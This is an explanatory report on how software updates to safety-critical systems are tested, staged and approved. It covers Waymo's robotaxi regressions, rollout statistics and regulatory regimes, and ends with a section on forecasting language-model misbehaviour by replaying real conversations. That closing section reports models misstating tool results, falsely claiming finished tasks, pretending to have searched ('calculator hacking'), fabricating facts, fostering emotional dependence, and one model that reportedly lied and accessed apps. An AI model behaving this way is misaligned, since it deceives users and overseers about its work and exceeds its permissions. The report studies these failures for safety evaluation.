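Waymo's general approval process includes simulation, but no public source shows whether Waymo simulated these particular repairs, in which situations or for how long. In the school bus filing, Waymo says only that the rollout followed "successful validation". In the June freeway filing, it describes what the new software does but not how the company tested it.

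In a December 2025 information request, NHTSA told Waymo to describe every test, analysis and simulation connected with school buses, including the dates, the criteria it used and the results. Waymo's answers do not appear to be public.

The dates in the filings do not show how long Waymo tested the school bus fix. Six days passed between the decision to release it and its arrival on the first cars, but the engineers had written it during October and could have started testing it then. The later violations do not show that Waymo tested too briefly, because even long simulations might have left out the situation that mattered, such as a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

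## Approval, staged rollout and the cost of delay

Once testing ends, someone has to decide whether to release the candidate version, how widely and how soon. The evidence will be incomplete, but waiting for more prolongs the risk if the cars keep driving with a known fault.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's reviewers judge each candidate against twelve criteria, which Favarò and colleagues describe. They fall roughly into three groups:

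| What reviewers examine | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Engineering of the car and the service | hazard analysis; cybersecurity; checks that each requirement is met |
| Predicted driving | collision avoidance tests; predicted collision rate; blocking or slowing traffic; obeying road rules; behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists; situations that could cause severe injury |
| Handling of known problems | worst plausible harm from each bug; risks that the requirements do not cover; monitoring of cars in service |

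Some criteria measure how well the car drives, while others check that engineers have finished a safety task. For example, any risk still above "very low" after engineers have reduced it becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline.

The criteria can conflict. Waymo's school bus regression involved features meant to stop its cars from blocking priority vehicles. Reviewers who looked only at blocked traffic might have seen nothing wrong with that release.

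Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. They expect industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. Waymo also doesn't combine the results into one score, because it thinks such different risks can't currently be added up. Reviewers weigh the results together, and no criterion formally outranks the others. A single event can still block a release or restrict a service already running, and both have happened at Waymo. Relying on judgement lets reviewers act on a danger that an average would hide, but it also means outsiders can't tell how close a release came to failing.

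At Waymo, a specialist oversees the method for each criterion and reports on the candidate. A steering committee of senior staff reads the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to relax a target after the results are known. A separate team of safety experts documents the process and looks for weaknesses, but its members are also Waymo employees. Koopman (2023) calls who decides on deployment, and on what basis, the most important ethical issue in automated driving. He sees heavy pressure to deploy and a lack of independent technical oversight.

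Other developers have published less about this decision. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, has set out the structure and topics of its safety case, the organised argument that its vehicles are safe. Favarò and colleagues argue that earlier publications, including Aurora's, didn't explain how a company uses such an argument to decide on a particular release. Their own criteria partly explain this, but they don't come with targets, so a reader still can't tell what result would be good enough.

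When the board approves a release, it also sets the mileage cap and divides the allowed miles among cities. The board can allow fewer miles in a city with much heavier rain than another, even if the car can legally drive in the rain in both. If an undiscovered fault causes one incident per million miles, a cap of 200,000 miles limits the expected number of incidents to 0.2.

### Starting with a small part of the fleet

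*Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) describes a strict staged rollout for experimental vehicles. It starts with a person driving the vehicle on a test site at up to about 5 km/h. The next stages are manual driving at higher speeds, automated driving with a safety driver, a rehearsal without guests, and a public demonstration on a test track. Each stage has its own operating conditions. A commercial company's rollout starts much further along, with a few cars carrying passengers.

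Software companies call the small first release a canary release. Part of the fleet runs the new version while the rest keeps the old one, and engineers compare them. Running both in the same city on the same days helps ensure that the weather affects them equally. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that the comparison is harder for machine-learning models when conditions are changing, because those changes may also have corrupted the data used to train the new version. It also treats the length of the comparison and the performance drop that triggers a rollback as choices to test by experiment rather than make by habit.

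Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a day and 5% of it receives the new version, so that group drives 50,000 miles a day. A regression that causes ten incidents per million miles would cause one in the group every two days on average. By the rule for failure-free testing, six days without such an incident would rule out a regression that frequent with 95% confidence. Ruling out one incident per million miles would take 60 incident-free days, and supporting a claim about deaths would take about 15 years.

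The company should write its rule for stopping the rollout before the rollout begins. For example, the rule could be that the first incident of a new kind sends every car back to the old version. The company also has to keep the old version ready to run, with maps and remote support that still work with it. Going back restores the fault the update was meant to fix, so the company may also need to restrict how the cars operate.

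A small first stage makes sense even when the company is very confident, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion demands. If that claim is wrong, the assessor is certain only that it fails at most once in 1,000. The upper limit on the chance of failure at the next demand is then:

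0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The overall limit is one in 100,000, about 10,000 times worse than the claim. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so proving an even stricter claim with the same confidence would not help. Strigini (2025) suggests adding a backup claim that limits the failure rate if the main claim is wrong. For a car, a simple emergency braking system might support such a claim. If the assessor could be certain of a backup limit of one in 10,000, the overall limit would fall to about one in a million.

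### How safe driving can justify more driving

Safe operation in the first stage of a rollout reduces doubt about the system's safety, which can justify a larger second stage. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how this could work for a new airliner. Flight tests might provide only about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million. The tests can't support a claim about that many flights, but they may support one about a small fleet's first six months. Safe operation during those months then provides evidence for the next six, when more aircraft are flying.

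Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast such a fleet may grow. They use CBI to find the lowest chance of getting through a stated amount of future operation without a mishap, such as an accident that the driving system causes. The assessor has to supply only P, the confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. If it does have one, let x be the chance that it would still have got through all its past operation. When the company plans k times as much operation again:

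chance of a mishap = (1 − P)(x − x^(k+1)) ÷ (P + (1 − P)x)

The assessor doesn't know x, so they use the value that gives the highest chance of a mishap. For k = 5, this x is about 70%. The worst case is an intermediate value because a much worse system would probably have failed already, while a much better one would probably get through the next stage too. If P is 92%, the highest chance of a mishap is just under 5%. One safe year therefore gives 95% confidence that the next five years will also be safe, provided the fleet stays the same size.

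If the fleet grows, it uses up those five years' worth of driving sooner. A fleet that adds cars at a steady rate accumulates miles in proportion to the square of time, so the future period is √(k + 1) − 1 times the past one:

| Future driving ÷ past driving | Future time ÷ past time, with steady growth | P needed for 95% confidence of no mishap |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 82% |
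| 5 | 1.45 | 92% |
| 100 | 9.05 | 95% |

An assessor who wants to predict 100 times as much driving as the fleet has done must start out about 95% confident. Predictions covering less driving require much less initial confidence, so it helps to expand in small steps.

Sudden fleet growth is a problem even after a safe start. In one example, five vehicles operate safely in a restricted site for two years, which earns ten more years of operation at that fleet size. If a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up that allowance in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year makes the allowance last more than 15 months.

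The method is harder to apply to cars on public roads, because nobody can plausibly claim that they have no dangerous faults. It still works for a short time if their accident rate is low enough to be negligible. In another example, an assessor is 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and each test car drives 10,000 km a month. To keep 90% confidence of no mishap, the company may next drive up to three times the distance it has already covered. It can run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 car-months allow 39 more, enough to run nine cars for another 4.3 months.

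The 90% doesn't apply to the first month, because there is no past driving to count. The chance of a mishap that month could be as high as 20%, which is the assessor's full initial doubt.

A single mishap destroys the confidence that the fleet has built up, and an update can do the same. Bishop and colleagues have not yet combined their method with the no-worse-than arguments that could carry the fleet's record over to a new version, so a company that updates its cars every few weeks would keep returning to the first stages of the rollout. The method therefore suits a new type of vehicle much better than a fleet with frequent updates.

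### When waiting costs more than releasing

A hypothetical case shows how delay can do harm. A fleet drives one million miles a day with a known fault that causes two incidents per million miles. Engineers have a fix and want to test it for ten days. The fix has a 10% chance of containing a regression that causes ten incidents per million miles, and the company would need five days to notice the regression and restore the old version.

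cost of testing first = 10 days × 2 incidents a day = 20 incidents

cost of releasing now = 10% × 5 days × 10 incidents a day = 5 expected incidents

Returning to the old version would bring back the known fault for the rest of the ten days, which adds one expected incident. Releasing now is still clearly better on these figures. The table shows how far each assumption would have to change, with the others held constant and that extra incident left out, before testing first became equally good:

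| Assumption | Value in the example | Value at which the choices are equal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of a regression | 10% | 40% |
| Incidents per million miles from the regression | 10 | 40 |
| Days until the company withdraws it | 5 | 20 |
| Incidents per million miles from the known fault | 2 | 0.5 |
| Share of those incidents that the repair prevents | 100% | 25% |
| Length of the test in days | 10 | 2.5 |
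| Harm per regression incident, compared with a known one | equal | 4 times |

The result is less certain than these wide margins suggest, because several assumptions may be wrong at once. A 20% chance of a regression that lasts ten days would make the choices equal. Five days may also be too optimistic, since Waymo's school bus regression stayed on the road for about two months. In the example, a regression that lasted 60 days would cause an expected 60 incidents, three times as many as running the test first.

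The example also assumes that the test finds every regression. If it finds only half of them, waiting prevents 2.5 expected incidents instead of 5, which strengthens the case for releasing now. A long test in a simulator that can't reproduce the likely regressions delays the update as much as an effective test of the same length, but with almost none of the benefit.

The company could also release the repair to 5% of the fleet for five days and then to every car. The rest of the fleet would have 9.5 incidents from the known fault in that time. A regression would cause about 2.5 incidents in the small group, but there is an 8% chance that it would cause none and reach the whole fleet unnoticed. These are the expected totals, again leaving out the old fault's return after a withdrawal:

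| Chance of a regression | Release to all now | 5% for five days, then all | Ten-day test, then all |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 30% | 15 | 11 | 20 |
| 50% | 25 | 13 | 20 |

Releasing to every car at once gives the fewest expected incidents until the chance of a regression passes about 22%. But the total varies much more than with a staged rollout. If the chance of a regression is 10%, a company that releases to every car at once will probably have no incidents, but it has a one in ten chance of having 50. With a staged rollout, it would usually have only about 12 in total even if there were a regression. A company that can't estimate the chance of a regression well has good reason to stage the release, because the expected number of incidents then changes so little with that chance.

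### Restricting the affected use

These calculations assume that the company keeps using the old version everywhere while it tests the repair. The company could instead stop using the cars where the fault appears, as Waymo did on freeways. Suppose the fault in the example occurs only at roadworks, which account for 3% of the fleet's miles, and the company keeps its cars away from nine out of ten roadworks. There would then be two incidents during the ten-day test instead of 20, fewer than if the company released the repair immediately, and nobody would be exposed to an untested version.

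The fleet would lose about 270,000 miles of service over ten days. If people drove those miles instead, they would have about 0.5 reported crashes at the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used. That number is modest, although a crash may do more harm than a typical incident. Detours could also add some risk.

A restriction works only if the company can tell where or when the fault will appear. It can look up many roadworks in advance, but a school bus may stop on almost any residential street. For school buses, the practical restriction is by time of day, which Austin's school district requested. If a company can't define which uses are affected, it must either suspend the whole service or accept the fault while it tests.

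### RAND's argument for early deployment

Delay does much more harm if the alternative to a driverless car is a human driver. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) makes this argument using a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who compared introducing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than people with waiting until they are nearly perfect. In all 500 scenarios, early introduction saved more lives in the long term, and in most of them it also did so in the short term.

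In one scenario, consumers can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of US driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other scenario, regulators require nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. These cars account for 80% of driving after 30 years instead of 40, but save 580,000 lives by 2070.

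In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) argue that the effects on safety may be much greater in the long term than in the short term. Cars introduced early have more years in which to save lives, and Kalra and Groves also assume that cars improve faster when they drive more. The model calculates the consequences of assumptions about adoption and improvement but does not predict either. Agreement across its 500 scenarios is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, since all of them could share a mistaken assumption. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing automated vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

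In practice, nobody could tell when a car had become 10% safer than human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving. Kalra pointed out that there was still no way to measure safety before wide use. The first cars that appear to meet such a standard might actually be slightly more dangerous than human drivers.

Real driving records can also cover too few miles to show how safe a system is. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. That is a higher rate than the US average of about one death per 80 million miles, but with only two events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 450% of that average. Waymo's safety research director agreed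 that there were too few miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Koopman told Zipper that companies should also "reset the odometer" after major updates, meaning that they should restart the mileage count.

Total deaths also depend on how much people travel. If driverless cars are 10% safer per mile but their convenience increases driving by more than 11%, deaths will rise. Zipper thinks extra travel is likely because the rides are pleasant.

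Other critics object to judging safety by total deaths alone. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that society might reject a fall in deaths among car occupants if more cyclists died. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that driverless cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. The example is deliberately extreme, but the school bus violations raised a similar concern.

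Koopman would instead set a minimum standard for each kind of safety. A car would have to be no more dangerous overall than comparable human-driven cars, add no substantial risk for any identifiable group, and avoid behaviour for which a person could lose their driving licence. Once a car met every standard, he would see no reason to wait for perfection. Kalra's conclusion is similar. She feared that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths, and thought the right time to deploy was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

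RAND's argument is weaker for an update than for a first release. An update replaces older software in the same car, so the only harm from delaying it is the harm the update would have prevented. The company can also often restrict the old version during testing, which nobody can do with the human drivers in RAND's comparison.

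## What regulators require before a change

In the United States, Waymo's Safety Board can release an ordinary software update without asking the federal government. Companies that make medical software or cars approved under European rules may need a regulator's agreement first. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rules | Who decides on an ordinary update | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
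| FDA change plans for medical AI | the manufacturer, within a plan the FDA has authorised | in use |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | the provider, but a substantial change needs a new assessment | rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UN Regulation 156, vehicle software | the manufacturer, unless the update affects the vehicle's approval | in force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 185, driverless cars | the manufacturer, under the same limit | not in force before the end of January 2027 |
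| China, vehicle software | the manufacturer after filing, but the government for automated driving | filing rules in force; new driving standard from July 2027 |
| US vehicle safety law | the manufacturer | in force |

### Planned changes to medical AI

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrained its device's software every few months would have to apply repeatedly. It can avoid this by describing future changes in a predetermined change control plan, included in its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

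The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, their likely effects, and the methods for developing and testing them. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that such guidance is not legally enforceable. A manufacturer must still follow a plan that the FDA has authorised, because doing so is a condition for making the changes without a new application.

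In a hypothetical case, a device reads a glucose sensor overnight and sounds an alarm when it predicts dangerously low blood sugar. It catches 95% of low episodes, but it also goes off on 20% of nights without one, so some patients switch it off. The manufacturer's plan covers only retraining the device once a year on new patients' data to reduce the false alarms. Letting the device control an insulin pump would change its purpose and require a new application.

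The manufacturer sets out the test protocol before any retraining:

- The test uses 400 nights with a low episode and 2,000 without, from clinics that supplied no training data.
- False alarms must fall by at least a quarter.
- The share of low episodes caught may fall by at most 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence.
- In no age group may the measured share fall by more than 5 points.
- If the new version fails any of these criteria, the old one stays in use.

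The retrained version sounds false alarms on 240 nights, down from 400 with the old one. It catches 8 low episodes that the old version missed and misses 10 that the old version caught, a net loss of 0.5 points. Allowing for chance, the true loss could be about 2.2 points, which is within the limit. But on the 60 nights from adolescents, it misses 6 episodes that the old version caught and catches only 1 that the old version missed. That is a loss of 8.3 points, so the manufacturer can't release the retrained version. The developers have to retrain the software and test it again, preferably on new nights.

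The FDA would review this protocol in advance, including whether 400 nights were enough. A manufacturer could propose simulated patients for part of the test, since the FDA has accepted a simulator in place of animal trials. The manufacturer would then have to show that the simulator predicts low blood sugar well. The first version of the UVA/Padova simulator did not predict it well.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application. Urgent repairs often don't require one. A manufacturer can usually proceed if it is only restoring a device to its authorised specification, and makers of the highest-risk devices can introduce some safety improvements while the FDA is still reviewing them. Manufacturers have ten working days to report a correction that reduces a risk to health, and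 they must still report malfunctions after any update.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act also allows providers to plan changes in advance. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification, and requires a new assessment, if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider defined and documented at the start are not substantial modifications.

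An unplanned repair is harder to classify because engineers who retrain a network to fix one fault may not know whether the change affects compliance until they have tested it. *Article 96* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June 2026 that the Commission's AI Office was still developing the guidelines.

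Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves. An independent body takes part for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Providers must test against measures and probability thresholds they set beforehand. The Act lets them use simulation but does not specify how much.

A provider that discovers its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable or withdraw it. Providers must also report serious incidents and monitor their systems for as long as the systems are in use. In exceptional cases, such as to protect life, a national authority can allow a system into use before its assessment is complete. Driverless cars fall mainly under vehicle law instead.

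### UN and EU rules for vehicle updates

European countries and many others, including Japan, use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before it goes on sale. Software updates complicate this because they can change a car long after its approval. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) addressed this in *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which focuses on how a manufacturer manages its updates.

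Under *UN Regulation No. 156*, an authority audits the manufacturer's procedures and issues a certificate for up to three years. The authority can check the procedures at any time and withdraw the certificate. It also tests a sample vehicle to see whether the manufacturer has put the documented measures in place. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026) describes how the agency, as the British approval authority, reviews the management system and interviews the people involved.

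For each update, the manufacturer must record its purpose, the systems it may affect, and whether it affects any approval. The manufacturer must also confirm that the update passed verification and validation. Its procedures must identify other systems that depend on the one being changed. This is useful because Waymo's school bus regression arose when new predictions fed into an older feature. But an auditor who checks that the procedure exists may never examine the update that goes wrong.

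If an update affects approved characteristics, the manufacturer must get the approval authority to extend the approval before releasing the update. Otherwise it can release the update once its own tests are complete. An urgent repair to approved behaviour could therefore take longer than one that doesn't affect the approval. EU vehicle law also requires manufacturers to act immediately on a serious risk. They can do this by disabling a function or recalling the cars while they prepare the repair.

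Countries disagree about whether the same authority should certify a manufacturer's procedures and approve its vehicles. Germany reported a case in which splitting these tasks between two authorities made assessment and enforcement difficult. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany proposed in March 2026 that one authority should do both. Britain replied that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that work with several authorities.

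The EU has more specific rules for driverless cars. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers cars that operate in a defined area, drive between fixed points or park themselves. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, considering accident data and how well careful people drive, and the authority assesses those criteria. Simulation counts as evidence if the authority finds the tools credible. Updates follow Regulation 156. The car must record which software version was running at each significant event, so investigators can connect an incident to an update.

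The first UN rules for fully driverless cars, Regulation 185, will take a similar approach. The UN notified member countries of the text on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will be adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. A parallel global regulation requires simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, followed by monitoring after release (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

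Crashes are too rare to show quickly that an update has made a fleet less safe, so regulators are looking for earlier indicators. In October 2026 the European Commission presented the UN group with a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The distance to the vehicle ahead was a fairly good indicator of risk. If it were used to compare one crash with one stretch of normal driving, the crash would be rated riskier about 88% of the time. A company could compare such measures before and after an update, although they would not reveal that a vehicle had misread a road sign on an empty road.

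Later that month, the Netherlands proposed extending the audit approach to AI. Authorities would check how a manufacturer manages data, trains models and controls changes, so that each model update would not need a new approval. This would speed up repairs but give authorities less chance to notice a bad update. Even with good procedures, a retrained network can get worse in ways its developers did not test.

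### Filing and approval in China

China's government is more involved in individual updates. Since 2021, carmakers have had to file remote updates with the industry ministry before releasing them, and they need approval to add or change automated driving functions remotely. In February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator tightened supervision of driver assistance. Carmakers must test an update thoroughly before filing it, and may not use remote updates to hide defects.

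An update that repairs a safety defect counts as a recall, so the carmaker also has to file a recall plan with the market regulator. A carmaker with an urgent repair therefore has more official steps to complete than one in the United States. The regulator can track the repair through the recall system.

China has also issued a mandatory standard for cars that drive themselves, with or without a person ready to take over. It does not cover ordinary driver assistance. GlobalAutoRegs lists its publication date as 30 July 2026. The standard applies to new models from 1 July 2027 and to all models a year later. Like the UN rules, it uses a safety case.

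### Recalls in the United States

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal law does not require them to get approval or submit test results before an ordinary update. A manufacturer can use whatever mix of simulation and road testing it considers adequate. If it decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it has five working days to notify NHTSA, and it must offer owners a free remedy.

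This lets a company send out an urgent repair before it files the recall, as Waymo did with its first school bus fix. Afterwards, the company reports how many vehicles have received the repair. NHTSA can investigate whether the repair works and order a better one, but by then cars have been driving with the first one. States can step in sooner if a company needs their permission to operate. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues Waymo's permits there, used that power to bar the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

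The UN's global regulation may not change this. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that countries are expected to begin incorporating such a regulation into their own law, but can decline if they explain why in writing. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on testing and on improvements after release. It is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

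### Whether any rule fixes the amount of simulation

No known rule requires a fixed duration or exposure of incident-free simulation before an update. The AI Act, Regulation 156 and the FDA's guidance leave the amount of testing to the manufacturer or to a plan the regulator reviews. The co-chair of the UN group that drafted Regulation 185 said the regulation relies more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). China is the most likely exception, because its delegate said its national rules add more detailed provisions to the UN draft.

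The original EU regulation on driverless cars suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible acceptance criterion. By the formula for failure-free testing, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. A thousand cars driving day and night would take almost three and a half years to accumulate those hours. The regulation does not require such a test, and it lets manufacturers use another measure if they can justify it.

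China's 2021 trial rules set a fixed minimum for road driving. Before a company could carry passengers or goods in a demonstration, its car had to complete 240 hours or 1,000 km of automated driving in the area without a traffic violation or an accident for which it was responsible. Driving 1,000 km without an at-fault accident rules out only rates above about one such accident every 330 km. The test could exclude a very poor system, but it is far too short to show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

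### The debate over fixed minimum tests

A fixed minimum would make companies easier to compare. Under the UN system, countries recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer could seek approval from whichever authority accepts the weakest evidence. If every authority required the same test, manufacturers would have less reason to do this.

A legal minimum test length would also protect testers from commercial pressure. A manager facing a launch date can usually find a reason to end a test early, but not if the law sets how long it must run. Careful companies would be less likely to lose business to competitors that test less. For this to work, companies would have to report every attempt, since a company that kept repeating the test would eventually pass by luck.

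The main objection to requiring a fixed amount of testing is that the same amount can provide very different evidence. Suppose the law requires a million simulated miles without an incident. In a city with a temporary sign every 5,000 miles, the car meets 200 signs, and reading them all correctly rules out misreading rates above 1.5%. On motorways with a sign every 50,000 miles, it meets only 20, which rules out rates above 14%. A company could satisfy the law more easily by choosing the motorways or by making the simulated drivers unrealistically careful. As computing becomes cheaper, a million simulated miles will also cost less, so the requirement will do less to stop careless companies.

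A fixed test can also be unsuited to a particular change. A corrected map label does not need the same test as a new model that controls the whole car, and a long test could delay an urgent repair while the old fault continues to injure people.

Regulators could avoid many of these problems by specifying the failure rate a company must demonstrate, the confidence level and the operational profile, instead of a fixed mileage. They could then calculate the exposure needed for each function. For sign reading, the requirement would be a number of independent signs, however many miles that took. Regulators could allow a shorter test for urgent repairs if the company restricted the affected use and released the new version in stages. They would still have to check the simulator against real driving.

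## Simulated deployment of language models

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, generates text in reply to a person's messages. Developers replace these models often. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

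A language model can hurt someone without controlling a machine, for example by giving a suicidal person unsafe advice or reinforcing a delusion. Many models also work as agents, which run programs and change files for a user and can damage computer systems. After a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and raise its standards for alignment, meaning how well a model does what people would want.

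In one way, language models are easier to test in simulation than cars, because a developer can give a new model a saved conversation word for word, while a simulated road only approximates a real one.

### Replaying real conversations

At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used saved conversations this way:

1. They took a random sample of recent conversations with the deployed model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
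2. The candidate version wrote the next reply.
3. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A grading program counted how often each known kind occurred, which gave a forecast.
5. After release, the same program counted the same behaviours in real use.

The sampled conversations follow the operational profile, but the candidate model writes only one reply in each, because nobody knows how the user would have responded to it. In early experiments, simulating further exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

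The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as help with self-harm, and nine involve mostly dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as claiming to have finished a task. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

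| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was right that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools' results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It was badly wrong about calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The rate was forecast to fall steeply, but it tripled and was 21 times higher than predicted.

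Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because some misbehaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, forecasts can achieve a high correlation by ranking them well and still miss the changes that matter for a release.

A better measure of the simulation is whether it predicts which behaviours will get worse. When the rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, covers 13 of these cases. The simulation was right in 12 of them and the existing test in 7.

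On average, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, although Williams and colleagues had also predicted that it would be. This was partly because many rates hardly changed. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for 8. The simulation is still more useful for a release decision, because assuming no change can never reveal a regression.

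Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. A company that approved releases on such forecasts would need a wide safety margin. The researchers also improved the simulation after OpenAI had released GPT-5.4, though before they looked at the model's behaviour in use, so these forecasts had an advantage that forecasts made before a release would lack.

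Outside researchers can't see private ChatGPT conversations, but they can run a weaker version of the test on public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### Why the forecasts went wrong

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own recorded conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any large difference had to come from the simulation. Differences caused by the simulation explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software generating the simulated replies differed from the software running ChatGPT,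 and say they have since fixed this.

Changes in how people use a model also matter. Misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Sampling the most recent conversations should help, but even those come from people using the old model. If the new model can handle longer tasks, people will give it longer tasks, which will be rare in the old conversations.

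Rare harms are even harder to detect in simulation. A harm that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service that handled 100 million conversations a day. Importance sampling could help, but old conversations may not trigger harms that depend on a new ability.

The search for new misbehaviour has had one success so far. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later showed that their audit would have found it before release. The behaviour was fairly common, so this result is little evidence of how well the audit finds rare misbehaviour.

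### Agents and their tools

An agent's next step depends on files, websites and programs that may have changed since the task was recorded, and an agent can use such tools hundreds of times in a single task. If testers let the candidate act on live systems, it could cause the damage they are trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to generate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model had the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

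To measure realism, the researchers showed a third model pairs of real and simulated endings to the same task. When the simulating model had none of these aids, the third model mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 12% of pairs. With all of them, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulation looks real, but a convincing simulation could still leave out the unusual tool response that causes a failure. The record of the original task also helps less when the new model approaches the task differently.

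### Graders that make mistakes

People can't read a million replies, so Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade them. Even a small error rate matters when the misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 are harmful, and the grader catches 9 of them but also flags one harmless reply in 1,000. It will flag about 109 replies, of which about 100 are harmless. If an update doubles the true rate of harmful replies, the flagged rate will rise by only about 8%.

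Comparing the forecast with real use may not reveal such errors, because the same grader produces both numbers. If the grader misses a kind of harm both in the simulation and after release, the forecast will look accurate. People therefore have to check a sample of the replies, including some that the grader passed.

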